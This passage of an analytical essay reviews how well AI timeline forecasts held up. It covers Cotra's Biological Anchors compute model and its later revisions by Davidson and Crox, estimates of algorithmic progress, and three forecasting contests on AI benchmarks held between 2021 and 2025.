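Cotra's forecast used four quantities: the computation required to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020, how fast better methods would reduce that amount, the price of computation, and developers' spending on it. The last three determine how fast effective compute grows, where effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gains from better methods. Transformative AI becomes affordable when effective compute reaches the amount required for training with 2020 methods.

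The requirement was hard to estimate because nobody had trained such a system. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, started from the human brain, which she took to perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as many. Existing neural networks have a fairly stable ratio of computation to parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and from that ratio she put the model's size at about $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters, slightly fewer than the synapses in a brain. Her formula for the training requirement was

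$$\text{training compute} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

Here $F$ is the number of operations per second of experience, and $K P^{\alpha}$ is the number of training examples that a model with $P$ parameters needs. $H$ is the "effective horizon length", roughly the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be months or years for learning to run a long project. The median requirement was about $10^{31}$ operations for short horizons and $10^{38}$ for long ones. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and weighted short, medium and long horizons separately. She also gave weight to three other comparisons with biology and left a remainder.

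| Hypothesis | Basis of the estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | The brain's computation up to age 32, about $10^{24}$ operations, times roughly 1,000 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | The formula above, with seconds or minutes per example | 20% |
| Genome | Training data in proportion to the size of the human genome | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | The formula above, with hours or days per example | 30% |
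| Long-horizon network | The formula above, with months or years per example | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in animal brains since the first neurons, about $10^{41}$ operations | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution estimate | 10% |

The evolution figure is mostly an estimate of the computation done by nematodes, which are tiny worms. Cotra multiplied their number, about $10^{21}$, by 10,000 operations a second each, and then by the roughly $10^{16}$ seconds since nervous systems appeared.

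In every estimate, she then ruled out amounts of computation below about $10^{23}$ operations and discounted amounts up to $10^{27}$. AlphaStar, a system that played the video game StarCraft II, had used about $10^{23}$ operations, and she reasoned that if so little computation were enough, some company would already have built transformative AI.

The last row is a catch-all hypothesis, but it covers only compute requirements above the evolution estimate, in which case Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century. She had no matching row for methods that needed unexpectedly little compute. The other rows covered some of these methods, though, because she counted any training run of about the right size as a success for its row, however it worked.

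To get a date, Cotra projected the largest training run anyone could afford in each future year, and lowered the whole range of requirements as methods improved. Her probability of transformative AI by a given year was the share of that range that the largest affordable run would cover. *Biological Anchors*, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives her result as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Her own summary, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), rounds the median to 2050.

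Three years later, her colleague Tom Davidson rebuilt the model in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). He dropped the assumption that hardware and algorithms improve at a fixed pace. In his version, their pace depends on research spending, which rises as advanced AI gets closer, and AI systems take over part of the research before they can do all of it. These structural changes moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

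### Growth of 3.6 or 10.7 times a year

In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI and computing. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) extends the comparison to Cotra's. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year, but it grew about 10.7 times a year.

GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about $10^{23}$ operations to train, which left a gap of about twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) to a typical estimate of the requirement. If effective compute grows by a factor $g$ each year, the time needed to close the gap is

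$$\text{years} = \frac{12}{\log_{10} g}$$

Growth by a factor of 3.6 a year gives 21.6 years, or about 2042 counting from 2020. A factor of 10.7 gives 11.7 years, or about 2032. Cotra's median was a decade later than 2042, so a constant growth rate only roughly approximates her model. In Davidson's version, for instance, growth in physical computing power slows to about 25% a year after 2029, because by then training uses the maximum share of the world's computing that he allowed.

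Crox's own post, *Takeoff speeds update*, instead gives about 2.5 for the original model and about 12 for the data. At those rates, the gap takes 30.2 and 11.1 years to close, respectively. The sources give different figures for the rate the forecasters had assumed, but nearly the same figure for the actual rate.

Most of the error came from algorithmic progress, which Cotra estimated at about 30% a year. Epoch's data showed roughly 200%, or a tripling. Dividing the forecast total growth of 3.6 times a year by 1.3 for algorithms gives an expected growth in physical computing power of about 2.8 times a year, compared with a measured 3.6. On a logarithmic scale, which is the appropriate one for compounding growth, algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall. The forecasts of spending and of the price of computation were close. Both forecasters ignored the lengthening of training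 runs, which contributed to the remaining shortfall.

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch's numbers, but Crox's post shows that getting this date takes a second correction. Replacing the growth rates alone moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the training requirement from $10^{36}$ operations to about $2 \times 10^{32}$, arguing that AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and so could not be as far from 100% as Davidson had supposed. That change alone gave 2032, and both together gave late 2028 (2030 is Crox's average over several scenarios). Crox calls the second change more debatable and admits that the 2.5% figure is a guess that is hard to support with data.

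### One study of image recognition

Cotra took her figure for algorithmic progress mainly from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. Their baseline was AlexNet, a program that set a record in 2012 for recognizing objects in photographs. They retrained six leading image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019, stopped each one when it matched AlexNet's score, and recorded the computation used. The 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. The computation needed therefore halved about every 16 months, so efficiency grew by about 70% a year.

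The study measured how much less compute researchers needed over time to match AlexNet's 2012 score. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. On an easy task, researchers have already found most of the ways to reduce compute. AlexNet's score was easy to match by 2019, but AI companies were working at the limit of what was possible, where much more improvement remained.

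Cotra also reduced the study's 70% to about 30%. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on a simple benchmark but could improve the training of transformative AI only by working on substitutes for it, and that such a system might need progress on vision, language and movement together. These arguments were sensible, but they all moved her estimate in the wrong direction. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for about a third of the gap between 30% and 200%, and the study's figure accounts for the other two thirds.

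Better evidence was available by January 2023, when Davidson cited an Epoch analysis that put the halving time for the same image task at 10 months instead of 16, or progress of about 130% a year. He added that language models seemed to him to be improving even faster. The choice of task therefore does not explain the whole error, because a second measurement of image recognition showed much faster progress than the first.

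### Newer estimates

Estimates have continued to rise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. The table shows how each estimate affects the gap of twelve orders of magnitude. The first four rows use the growth in physical computing power that Cotra and Davidson expected, and the last two use the measured growth.

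| Algorithmic progress | Effective compute per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (Cotra) | ×3.6 | 21.6 |
| 70% (image study, unadjusted) | ×4.7 | 17.8 |
| 130% (later image analysis) | ×6.4 | 14.9 |
| 200% (Epoch's figure for recent AI) | ×8.3 | 13.1 |
| 200%, with measured computing growth | ×10.7 | 11.7 |
| 500% (Ho and colleagues), with measured computing growth | ×21.6 | 9.0 |

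Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in model capabilities. He reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and that public estimates of their training computation had usually been too high. Growth of 3.6 times a year from GPT-3's $10^{23}$ operations would have reached about $2 \times 10^{26}$ by 2026. If analysts have overestimated the computation used to train strong models, they have also attributed to computing power some of the gains that came from better methods, and the tripling in Epoch's data may be too low.

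These numbers are much less certain than counts of chips or dollars. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* compares successive versions of Qwen, a family of Chinese language models, and estimates a gain of about fourfold a year from a handful of data points that range from no improvement to tenfold. As Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains, the number covers any reduction in the training computation needed for a given level of ability, including reductions from better data, so "algorithmic" is something of a misnomer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* tries to list the inventions responsible. Splitting a model into specialist parts, only some of which run at a time, made training perhaps two or three times as efficient, and five other well-known design changes together multiplied efficiency by less than 1.5. Inventions of that size would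 account for only a small part of the 729-fold gain that comes from tripling efficiency every year for six years.

### Three criticisms, checked against events

Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He distrusted the biological comparisons, and he expected researchers to find a new way of building AI that would make the calculation irrelevant. He also argued that if existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, people would find better ones before then, so the forecast date should be earlier.

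Yudkowsky was right that the forecast date was too late, but the reason he expected has held up less well. Alexander argues that through early 2026 progress came from larger training runs and steadily better versions of the same basic technology, as Cotra had assumed. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) replies that reasoning models, which do extra computation while answering, were the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter on that post objects that the extra computation soon costs more than hiring people, so the gain was large but could not continue for long.

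The timing supports Alexander. Crox published in February 2025, a few months after the first reasoning models came out, and mostly left out their effects. Effective compute was already growing by a factor of about 12 a year. The gap between forecast and outcome therefore existed before reasoning models, though they may have widened it.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, had answered Yudkowsky at the time in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He wrote that most of the attack concerned assumptions the report did not make about how transformative AI would be developed. He argued elsewhere that the method was useful for "bounding, not pinpointing" timelines. Nothing has happened since to contradict the report's limit on how late transformative AI is likely to arrive. But the report also gave only a 10% chance that it would arrive by 2031, which now looks much too low as a limit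 on how early.

A pseudonymous blogger, Nostalgebraist, complained that the model looked elaborate but depended on one or two inputs. He thought the main one was Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computation, and mentioned algorithmic progress almost in passing. The price forecast was good, so he picked the wrong input, but he was right that the result depended on very few of them. An error in a yearly rate compounds, unlike an error in a starting value. Yearly growth factors of 3.0 and 1.3 give results that differ by a factor of only 2.3 after one year, but about 4,300 after ten.

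Alexander goes further and says that the choice among biological comparisons hardly mattered, because the high and low ones cancel. This holds for the average Cotra computed, but not for a reader who favors one row of her table. Short and long horizons differ by seven orders of magnitude, a gap that takes 12.6 years to close at 3.6-fold annual growth and 6.8 years at 10.7-fold. Crox moved the date further by cutting the compute requirement by almost four orders of magnitude than by correcting the growth rates.

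Two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, made the third criticism, that "the uncertainty from the model is probably too low" because Cotra had entered the price trend and algorithmic progress as single values instead of ranges. He also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she expected. The report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that forecasters now consider most likely, which supports his criticism.

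A range fitted to Cotra's sources would have shown how strongly the date depended on this input, and might have prompted someone to look for better data, but it would still have been centered too low. Besides the image study, she had a summary of progress in six other fields of computing, with halving times from 13 to 36 months, and a study of optimization software that gave 13 months. Those figures correspond to progress of between 26% and 90% a year. A rate of 200% means a halving every 7.6 months, much faster than any of her sources gave.

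### Cotra's caveats and the argument of 2026

Cotra acknowledged in the report that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on that input than on any of the other three. When she posted the *Draft report on AI timelines*, she said that the numbers were very much in flux, that most of her effort had gone into the structure, and that there might well be errors. She asked readers not to share the key graphics on social media. By 2022 she had moved her own median forecast to about 2040.

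In early 2026 Alexander defended the report as nearly right, arguing that with one input corrected it would have been remarkably far-sighted and most of its contemporary critics would have looked foolish. Some of its details do look good. To show what short-horizon training could achieve, Cotra described a customer service system that starts as a language model trained on internet text, then learns from transcripts of real calls, and finally from human ratings. Companies later built chatbots in much the same way. Drexler, writing a year before Cotra, had not combined these steps.

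*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* criticizes the report for forecasting a date in the 2050s. It argues that averaging several estimates helps only if the process that produced them is sound, and that a process that counts nematodes is too far removed from the question. It also says the report probably made the policies of effective altruists worse. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, and it funded much early work on AI risk. The claim about its policies remains unproven because the essay names no decision that the report made worse. Still, a funder who trusted the 2050s date would have had less reason to hurry.

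One commenter on the essay thought Cotra should have kept the median forecast private. In 2015 the commenter had to estimate the future market for carbon fiber in cars, and found that reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart. He reported that spread instead of a single figure, along with a chart of possible paths and how to respond to each. A similar warning would have suited Bio Anchors, whose median was its most memorable and least reliable part. But publishing the model itself was useful, because access to every input let Davidson extend it and Crox correct it.

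### Wrong value or missing hypothesis

The argument for a wrong value is that Cotra's framework already included algorithmic progress, but she set it too low. Raising that input alone from 30% to 200% removes more than eight of the 21.6 years. Davidson's revision also supports this argument. He gave the model a richer structure, with spending and automation driving research, but kept the growth inputs low, and his forecast was still too slow.

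The forecast may be missing a hypothesis. Estimates of algorithmic progress have been corrected repeatedly, from 70% to 130% to 200% to 500% a year, which may mean that the model has the wrong form. Crox concedes that better algorithms may not act as a simple multiplier on computing power. The way the requirement was tied to a date may also be flawed. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander relays David Schneider-Joseph's point that Cotra's adjustment from brains to machines relied on comparisons such as kidneys with dialysis machines and leaves with solar panels, which would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. If so, the requirement was not tied to the methods of 2020, and it is unclear from which year to start counting improvements. Twenty years of progress amounts to 2.3 orders of magnitude at 30% a year and 9.5 at 200%.

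On balance, the error in growth was a wrong value within Cotra's framework, since each successive estimate fits into the framework without altering it. The estimates also used different tasks and methods, so they do not show a single trend exceeding every forecast. This verdict is easier to reach because "algorithmic progress" is a broad category that includes any new idea that saves training computation. The framework could therefore accommodate many surprises that a narrower one would have missed.

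Cotra's estimate of the training requirement is still untested. If effective compute has grown 10.7 times a year since GPT-3, it had reached about $10^{29}$ operations by the end of 2026 and will reach about $10^{31}$ by the end of 2028. If transformative AI arrived then, the typical estimate of $10^{35}$ would have been about four orders of magnitude too high. Cotra would also have given too little weight to her short-horizon hypothesis, which had a median of about $10^{31}$ and to which she gave 20%.

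## Forecasting contests on AI benchmarks, 2021 to 2025

Three contests between 2021 and 2025 collected forecasts of the next year's AI benchmark scores from hundreds of people. These forecasts are much easier to check than Cotra's estimate of the computation that transformative AI requires, which nobody can check yet. The forecasters gave their probabilities before the results existed, so the record doesn't depend on memories of what they expected.

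### Four benchmarks on Hypermind

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, and his research group opened the first contest in August 2021. They ran it on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to the accuracy of their probabilities. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, spread over the four years.

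MATH consists of 12,500 problems from high school mathematics competitions, and a model must produce each answer instead of choosing from a list. MMLU is the set of exam questions in 57 subjects described earlier. The third benchmark, Something Something v2, tests whether a system can recognize what happens in a short video. The fourth measures robustness, using small photographs slightly altered to fool the system.

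| Benchmark | Crowd forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals. Cotra, writing in 2023 on the blog Planned Obsolescence, says the forecasters had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. The other two results were within the range the crowd considered plausible. Only the robustness result was below the forecast, which worried Steinhardt because it suggested that AI capabilities were improving faster than safety.

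Ordinary progress in language models caused the MMLU miss. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) lists the dates of the record scores. DeepMind's Gopher reached 60.0% in December 2021, which already beat the forecast for June 2022. Chinchilla, also from DeepMind, reached 67.5% in March 2022 with a quarter as many parameters. Better training more than made up for the smaller size, a kind of progress that Cotra's 2020 report also underestimated.

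The MATH result depended partly on chance, because Google published it on June 30, 2022, the day the question closed. The best published score until then was 6.9%, so if Google had waited one more day, the crowd would have looked slightly too optimistic. The timing matters more for the forecasters' contest scores than for what their error shows about AI progress. They had predicted 52% for June 2025, and AI had almost reached that level three years early.

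### How Minerva reached 50.3%

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google built its system, Minerva, from PaLM, a general language model with up to 540 billion parameters. Google first trained PaLM further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, keeping the formulas that earlier tools for collecting web text had often stripped out. The researchers then showed the model four worked examples before each problem, so that it wrote out its reasoning before answering.

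Finally, they had the largest model attempt each problem 64 times and took its most common answer. This works because a problem usually has many possible wrong answers but very few right ones. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 30% of its attempts, and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time. A single attempt will probably fail, but over 64 attempts the right answer comes up about 19 times and the most common wrong answer at most about 6, so the most common answer is nearly always right. The method fails when the model makes the same mistake more often than it succeeds.

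Lewkowycz and colleagues tested three sizes of model on MATH, which shows how much each change contributed.

| Parameters | PaLM | After mathematical training | With majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Model size alone did little to raise scores. The largest PaLM scored below the crowd's forecast, while the smallest Minerva, with majority voting, scored about twice the forecast. Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested davinci-002, a general model that OpenAI already offered to the public. It scored 19.1%, which was also above the forecast, but nobody had published that score before.

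### Whether forecasters had considered these methods

Forecasters' main source of evidence about MATH in 2021 was the paper that introduced it, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021). The paper found that no model scored above 6.9% and that scores rose very slowly with model size. If the trend continued, a model would need about $10^{35}$ parameters to reach 40%.

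Two of their results are enough to reproduce that figure. A GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 6.9%. The gain per tenfold increase in size was therefore

$$\frac{6.9 - 5.4}{\log_{10} 15} \approx 1.3 \text{ points}$$

At that rate, going from 6.9% to 40% would take about 26 more tenfold increases in model size. The same trend predicts a score of about 10% for a model with 540 billion parameters, and PaLM, which has that many, scored 8.8%. The comparison is rough because the GPT-2 models had extra mathematical training, but the trend in size seems to have held up well. The extrapolation failed because it assumed that only size would change.

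Hendrycks and colleagues had also tried other methods. They built a large collection of mathematics exercises for training, and found that it let a model match one 130 times larger. This was at most a weak hint about Minerva, because both models scored between 5% and 6%, and nothing in the data pointed to a gain of 25 points. When they asked models to write out their steps before answering, accuracy fell. They concluded that large gains would need new algorithms, but didn't say how long those would take to arrive.

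The contest's rules also covered some of the possibilities, allowing models to use "scratch space" before answering and to train on anything except the test questions. Majority voting was the part of Minerva that forecasters were least likely to have considered, since Lewkowycz and colleagues credit it to a 2022 paper. But Minerva scored 33.6% without it, far above the 20% that the crowd had thought extremely unlikely, so a missing idea can't account for most of the error.

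The crowd's longer-range forecast of 52% for 2025 suggests that forecasters expected someone to find much better methods, but gave too little probability to this happening within ten months.

Eli Lifland, one of the contestants, came to a similar view in his *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*. He writes that he underestimated how many easy improvements people would find once GPT-3 had drawn attention to language models. He also gave too little weight to how quickly scores usually rise on new language benchmarks. On SuperGLUE, a set of reading and reasoning tasks, AI passed the human score in about a year and a half. On LAMBADA, another benchmark, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster could have looked up such cases and widened her range without knowing how the improvement would come about.

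### Small prizes and a narrow interface

Several factors may partly explain the forecasters' poor results. The prizes were small, averaging about $80 per participant for each benchmark, or $20 for each yearly question. On some questions, Hypermind's interface limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities, which may have made their intervals too narrow. People who usually forecast politics may also have lacked the skills for questions about AI.

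The interface's limit on how widely forecasters could spread their distributions may explain part of the MMLU miss, but Lifland's own forecasts indicate that it explains little of the larger miss on MATH. On MATH, he had not used the widest spread available, and he thought it 90% likely that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile if he could have drawn any distribution. On MMLU, he had complained about the limit in his notes at the time, and he thought there was a 40% chance that it had pushed the result outside his 90% interval.

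Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast by Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. The group predicted the MATH score for 2026, using a tool that did not limit the spread of the forecast. Minerva scored 50.3% in 2022, which was already around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. Better pay and better software had not prevented the error. However, Lifland belonged to Samotsvety, so the two checks may not be independent.

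Lifland's wider record also suggests that he tends to be overconfident when he forecasts quantities, including on subjects well beyond AI. On Metaculus, another forecasting site, nearly all his yes-or-no predictions near 0% and 100% had come out right, but the results of his numerical forecasts fell in the most surprising 5% of his distribution too often. He suggests adding a small, very wide component to each forecast to allow for unknown causes.

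Steinhardt's own expectations had been even further from the result than the crowd's. When the forecasts came in, he was surprised that anyone expected 52% by 2025, and he wasn't sure the top of his own range would have included 50%. He suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse still, but few had recorded a forecast.

### The second year

After the surprise, Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023 in a one-hour exercise with his research group. They listed ways to improve on Minerva and estimated how many points each would add. For example, a better way to choose among answers than majority voting might add 8, and more training data about 5. They also extrapolated from past progress on MATH. Continuing the recent trend would have given 85.1%, but progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after an initial jump, so they assumed 60% of the earlier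 pace and got 71%. Steinhardt then moved his median up slightly toward the Metaculus forecast.

| | Hypermind median | Steinhardt median | Metaculus median | Result, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 64.1% | 73% | 74% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 72.5% | 82% | Similar to Steinhardt's | 86.4% |

The two Hypermind medians are the ones Steinhardt saw in July 2022, and the contest stayed open until mid-August. On MATH the Hypermind crowd did reasonably well, with the result inside its range. On MMLU it missed badly for the second year running, and this time the missing information was easy to find. Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%, but Minerva was better on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up 19 of the 57. A system as good as Chinchilla on the rest and as good as Minerva on those 19 would score

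$$67.5 + (75.0 - 54.9) \times \frac{19}{57} = 74.2$$

The Hypermind median for a year later was therefore lower than the score available from combining two systems that already existed.

Steinhardt's results landed at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. His reasoning was less accurate than his forecasts. He had forgotten that newer models would train on more general text as well as being larger. A better way of choosing among answers did appear and added about 10 points, but it didn't count because its developers had trained it on data that the contest's rules excluded. He warns that two questions are too few to prove much. Still, listing the possible improvements one by one gave him a much better forecast than relying on his general impression had a year earlier.

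Neither year's surprise was enough to correct the Hypermind crowd's initial long-range forecasts. The crowd had predicted 52% accuracy on the MATH dataset for the middle of 2025, but a similar Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), resolved at 94.8% at the beginning of that year.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The second contest required much more effort from its participants. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biology. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed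 the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and then in mixed groups. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that they typically spent dozens of hours on the contest, so small stakes and lack of effort are weak explanations for any errors in their forecasts.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred. One of these outcomes concerned QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

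| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Google's Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH while the tournament was running. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best score in 2024 was only 55%. They raised their forecasts considerably by the final stage, and one participant cited the Hypermind result as a warning not to underestimate progress again. The final forecasts were still too low, with the experts' median for 2024 at 80% and their 95th percentile at 95%.

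The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly competition for the best high school students. Shortly before the July 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that no AI had yet achieved a gold-medal score. That month, an experimental OpenAI language model earned 35 of the 42 points, enough for gold, according to an announcement reproduced on Simon Willison's blog. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* reports that the researchers used general reasoning methods, with more computation while answering, instead of tools made for mathematics.

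After Minerva, Lifland moved his median date for an Olympiad gold from 2047 to 2033, but even this large revision left his forecast eight years too late. A later case covers forecasts about unsolved research problems.

By Bayes' rule, the gold medal favors the experts' view over the superforecasters' by a factor of 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65, but this assumes the outcomes are independent. The same advances in language models raised all four, so the evidence favors the experts on AI by much less than 65 to 1.

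Discussion did not always improve the forecasts, and a format that rewards persuasion can pull the better-informed group toward the other. Participants in the tournament also forecast the cost of the most expensive AI training run in 2030. The experts started with much higher numbers than the superforecasters but lowered them during the debate, and the final medians were around $100 million to $180 million. Cotra, writing on Planned Obsolescence, thought that both groups were massively underestimating spending and that the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025.

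### Simple rules and green technology

Forecasters did not underestimate every technology. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were further off.

| | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tons a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

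The experts may therefore have been more accurate on AI partly because they tend to expect fast progress in their own field. That expectation was correct for AI but not for climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that both did much better than educated members of the public.

Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence of beating the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

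A trend line would not necessarily have predicted the AI results. Many of the 38 questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, where predicting little change is hard to beat. Trends on a new benchmark are also much less clear. In 2021, extrapolating the trend in model size gave a MATH score of about 10% for a model like PaLM, which was much too low. A year later, extrapolating the trend since the benchmark's release gave 85.1% for 2023, far above the actual 69.6%.

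To learn whose views on long-run dangers deserve more trust, the institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, but this is limited evidence because so few questions have resolved. The next group resolves in 2030 and includes whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

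### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The third contest had a very different group of forecasters. AI Digest, a publication that explains AI developments, recruited 421 people, mainly through social media and its newsletter, to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Cotra came third on the leaderboard. Epoch AI found that 73% of participants reported some professional or academic experience in AI, although most of these had five years or less. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes.

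Five of the questions were about benchmarks related to AI research. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, where a score of 1.0 matches a human expert. SWE-bench Verified tests repairs to real software, Cybench uses problems from security competitions, OSWorld tests simple computer tasks, and FrontierMath contains very difficult mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
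|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

These medians are much more accurate than the 2021 crowd's. The worst, on Cybench, was a forecast gain of 27 points, or 57% of the actual 47-point gain. On MATH, the Hypermind crowd had predicted a gain of about 6 points, or 13% of the actual 43-point gain.

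Some of the accuracy came from errors that canceled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that scored about 25% on FrontierMath in the company's own tests. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterward. The combined forecast was almost exactly right. An Epoch AI analyst wrote in May 2025 that he expected the score to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year, which was also too high.

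The remaining questions concerned effects outside the laboratory. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents a baseline of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by December the correct baseline was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the baseline provided, and the same multiple of the correct baseline would have been about $22 billion. The outdated baseline therefore explains at most about half of the error on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from underestimating growth, as many respondents extrapolated a doubling or tripling each year and revenue grew by a factor of 4.8.

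Forecasters in the survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise the danger ratings it assigns to its own models. The median forecast was 60% for a rise in the cybersecurity rating and 65% for a rise in the autonomous action rating, and both rose. The median was 30% for the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rating, which also rose. Many respondents had argued correctly that models would have difficulty inventing truly new threats, but they had not expected that a model could also reach the higher rating by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training.

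When an event given a 30% chance happens, that is weak evidence of bad judgment, since such events should happen three times in ten. The three answers have an average squared error of 0.26, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, but that difference is not meaningful with only three questions.

By contrast, forecasters overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did, up from roughly 0.4%. Some had expected AI's effects on jobs to cause a sharp rise in concern.

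### What had improved by 2025

The contests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison of skill. The AI Digest respondents followed AI closely and expected rapid progress, which gave them an advantage in a year when progress was rapid. They predicted about one year ahead, while the Olympiad gold came almost three years after the tournament closed. Many of them also answered after seeing o3. In 2021, forecasters had only one paper on MATH and results from a few models that could barely do the problems.

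Two features of the survey do suggest better judgment. Its benchmark errors went in both directions. Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated them on Cybench, whereas a crowd that was simply optimistic would have overestimated most benchmarks. The respondents who gave 80% intervals were also reasonably well calibrated on the benchmarks. Between 70% and 87% of their intervals contained the result, depending on the question, compared with only 58% for revenue. About a third of respondents gave intervals, and they may have been the more careful ones.

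Epoch AI suggests that the survey's forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. This explanation only partly fits revenue, because the forecasters knew the companies' past growth and extrapolated it, but growth then sped up.

Better short-run forecasts didn't settle the disagreement over when human-level machines would arrive. People who expected them after 2030 predicted benchmark results only slightly more accurately than people who expected them by then. Someone can expect high test scores and still think general AI is decades away if she believes the tests leave out much of what matters.

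### Weight, value or measure

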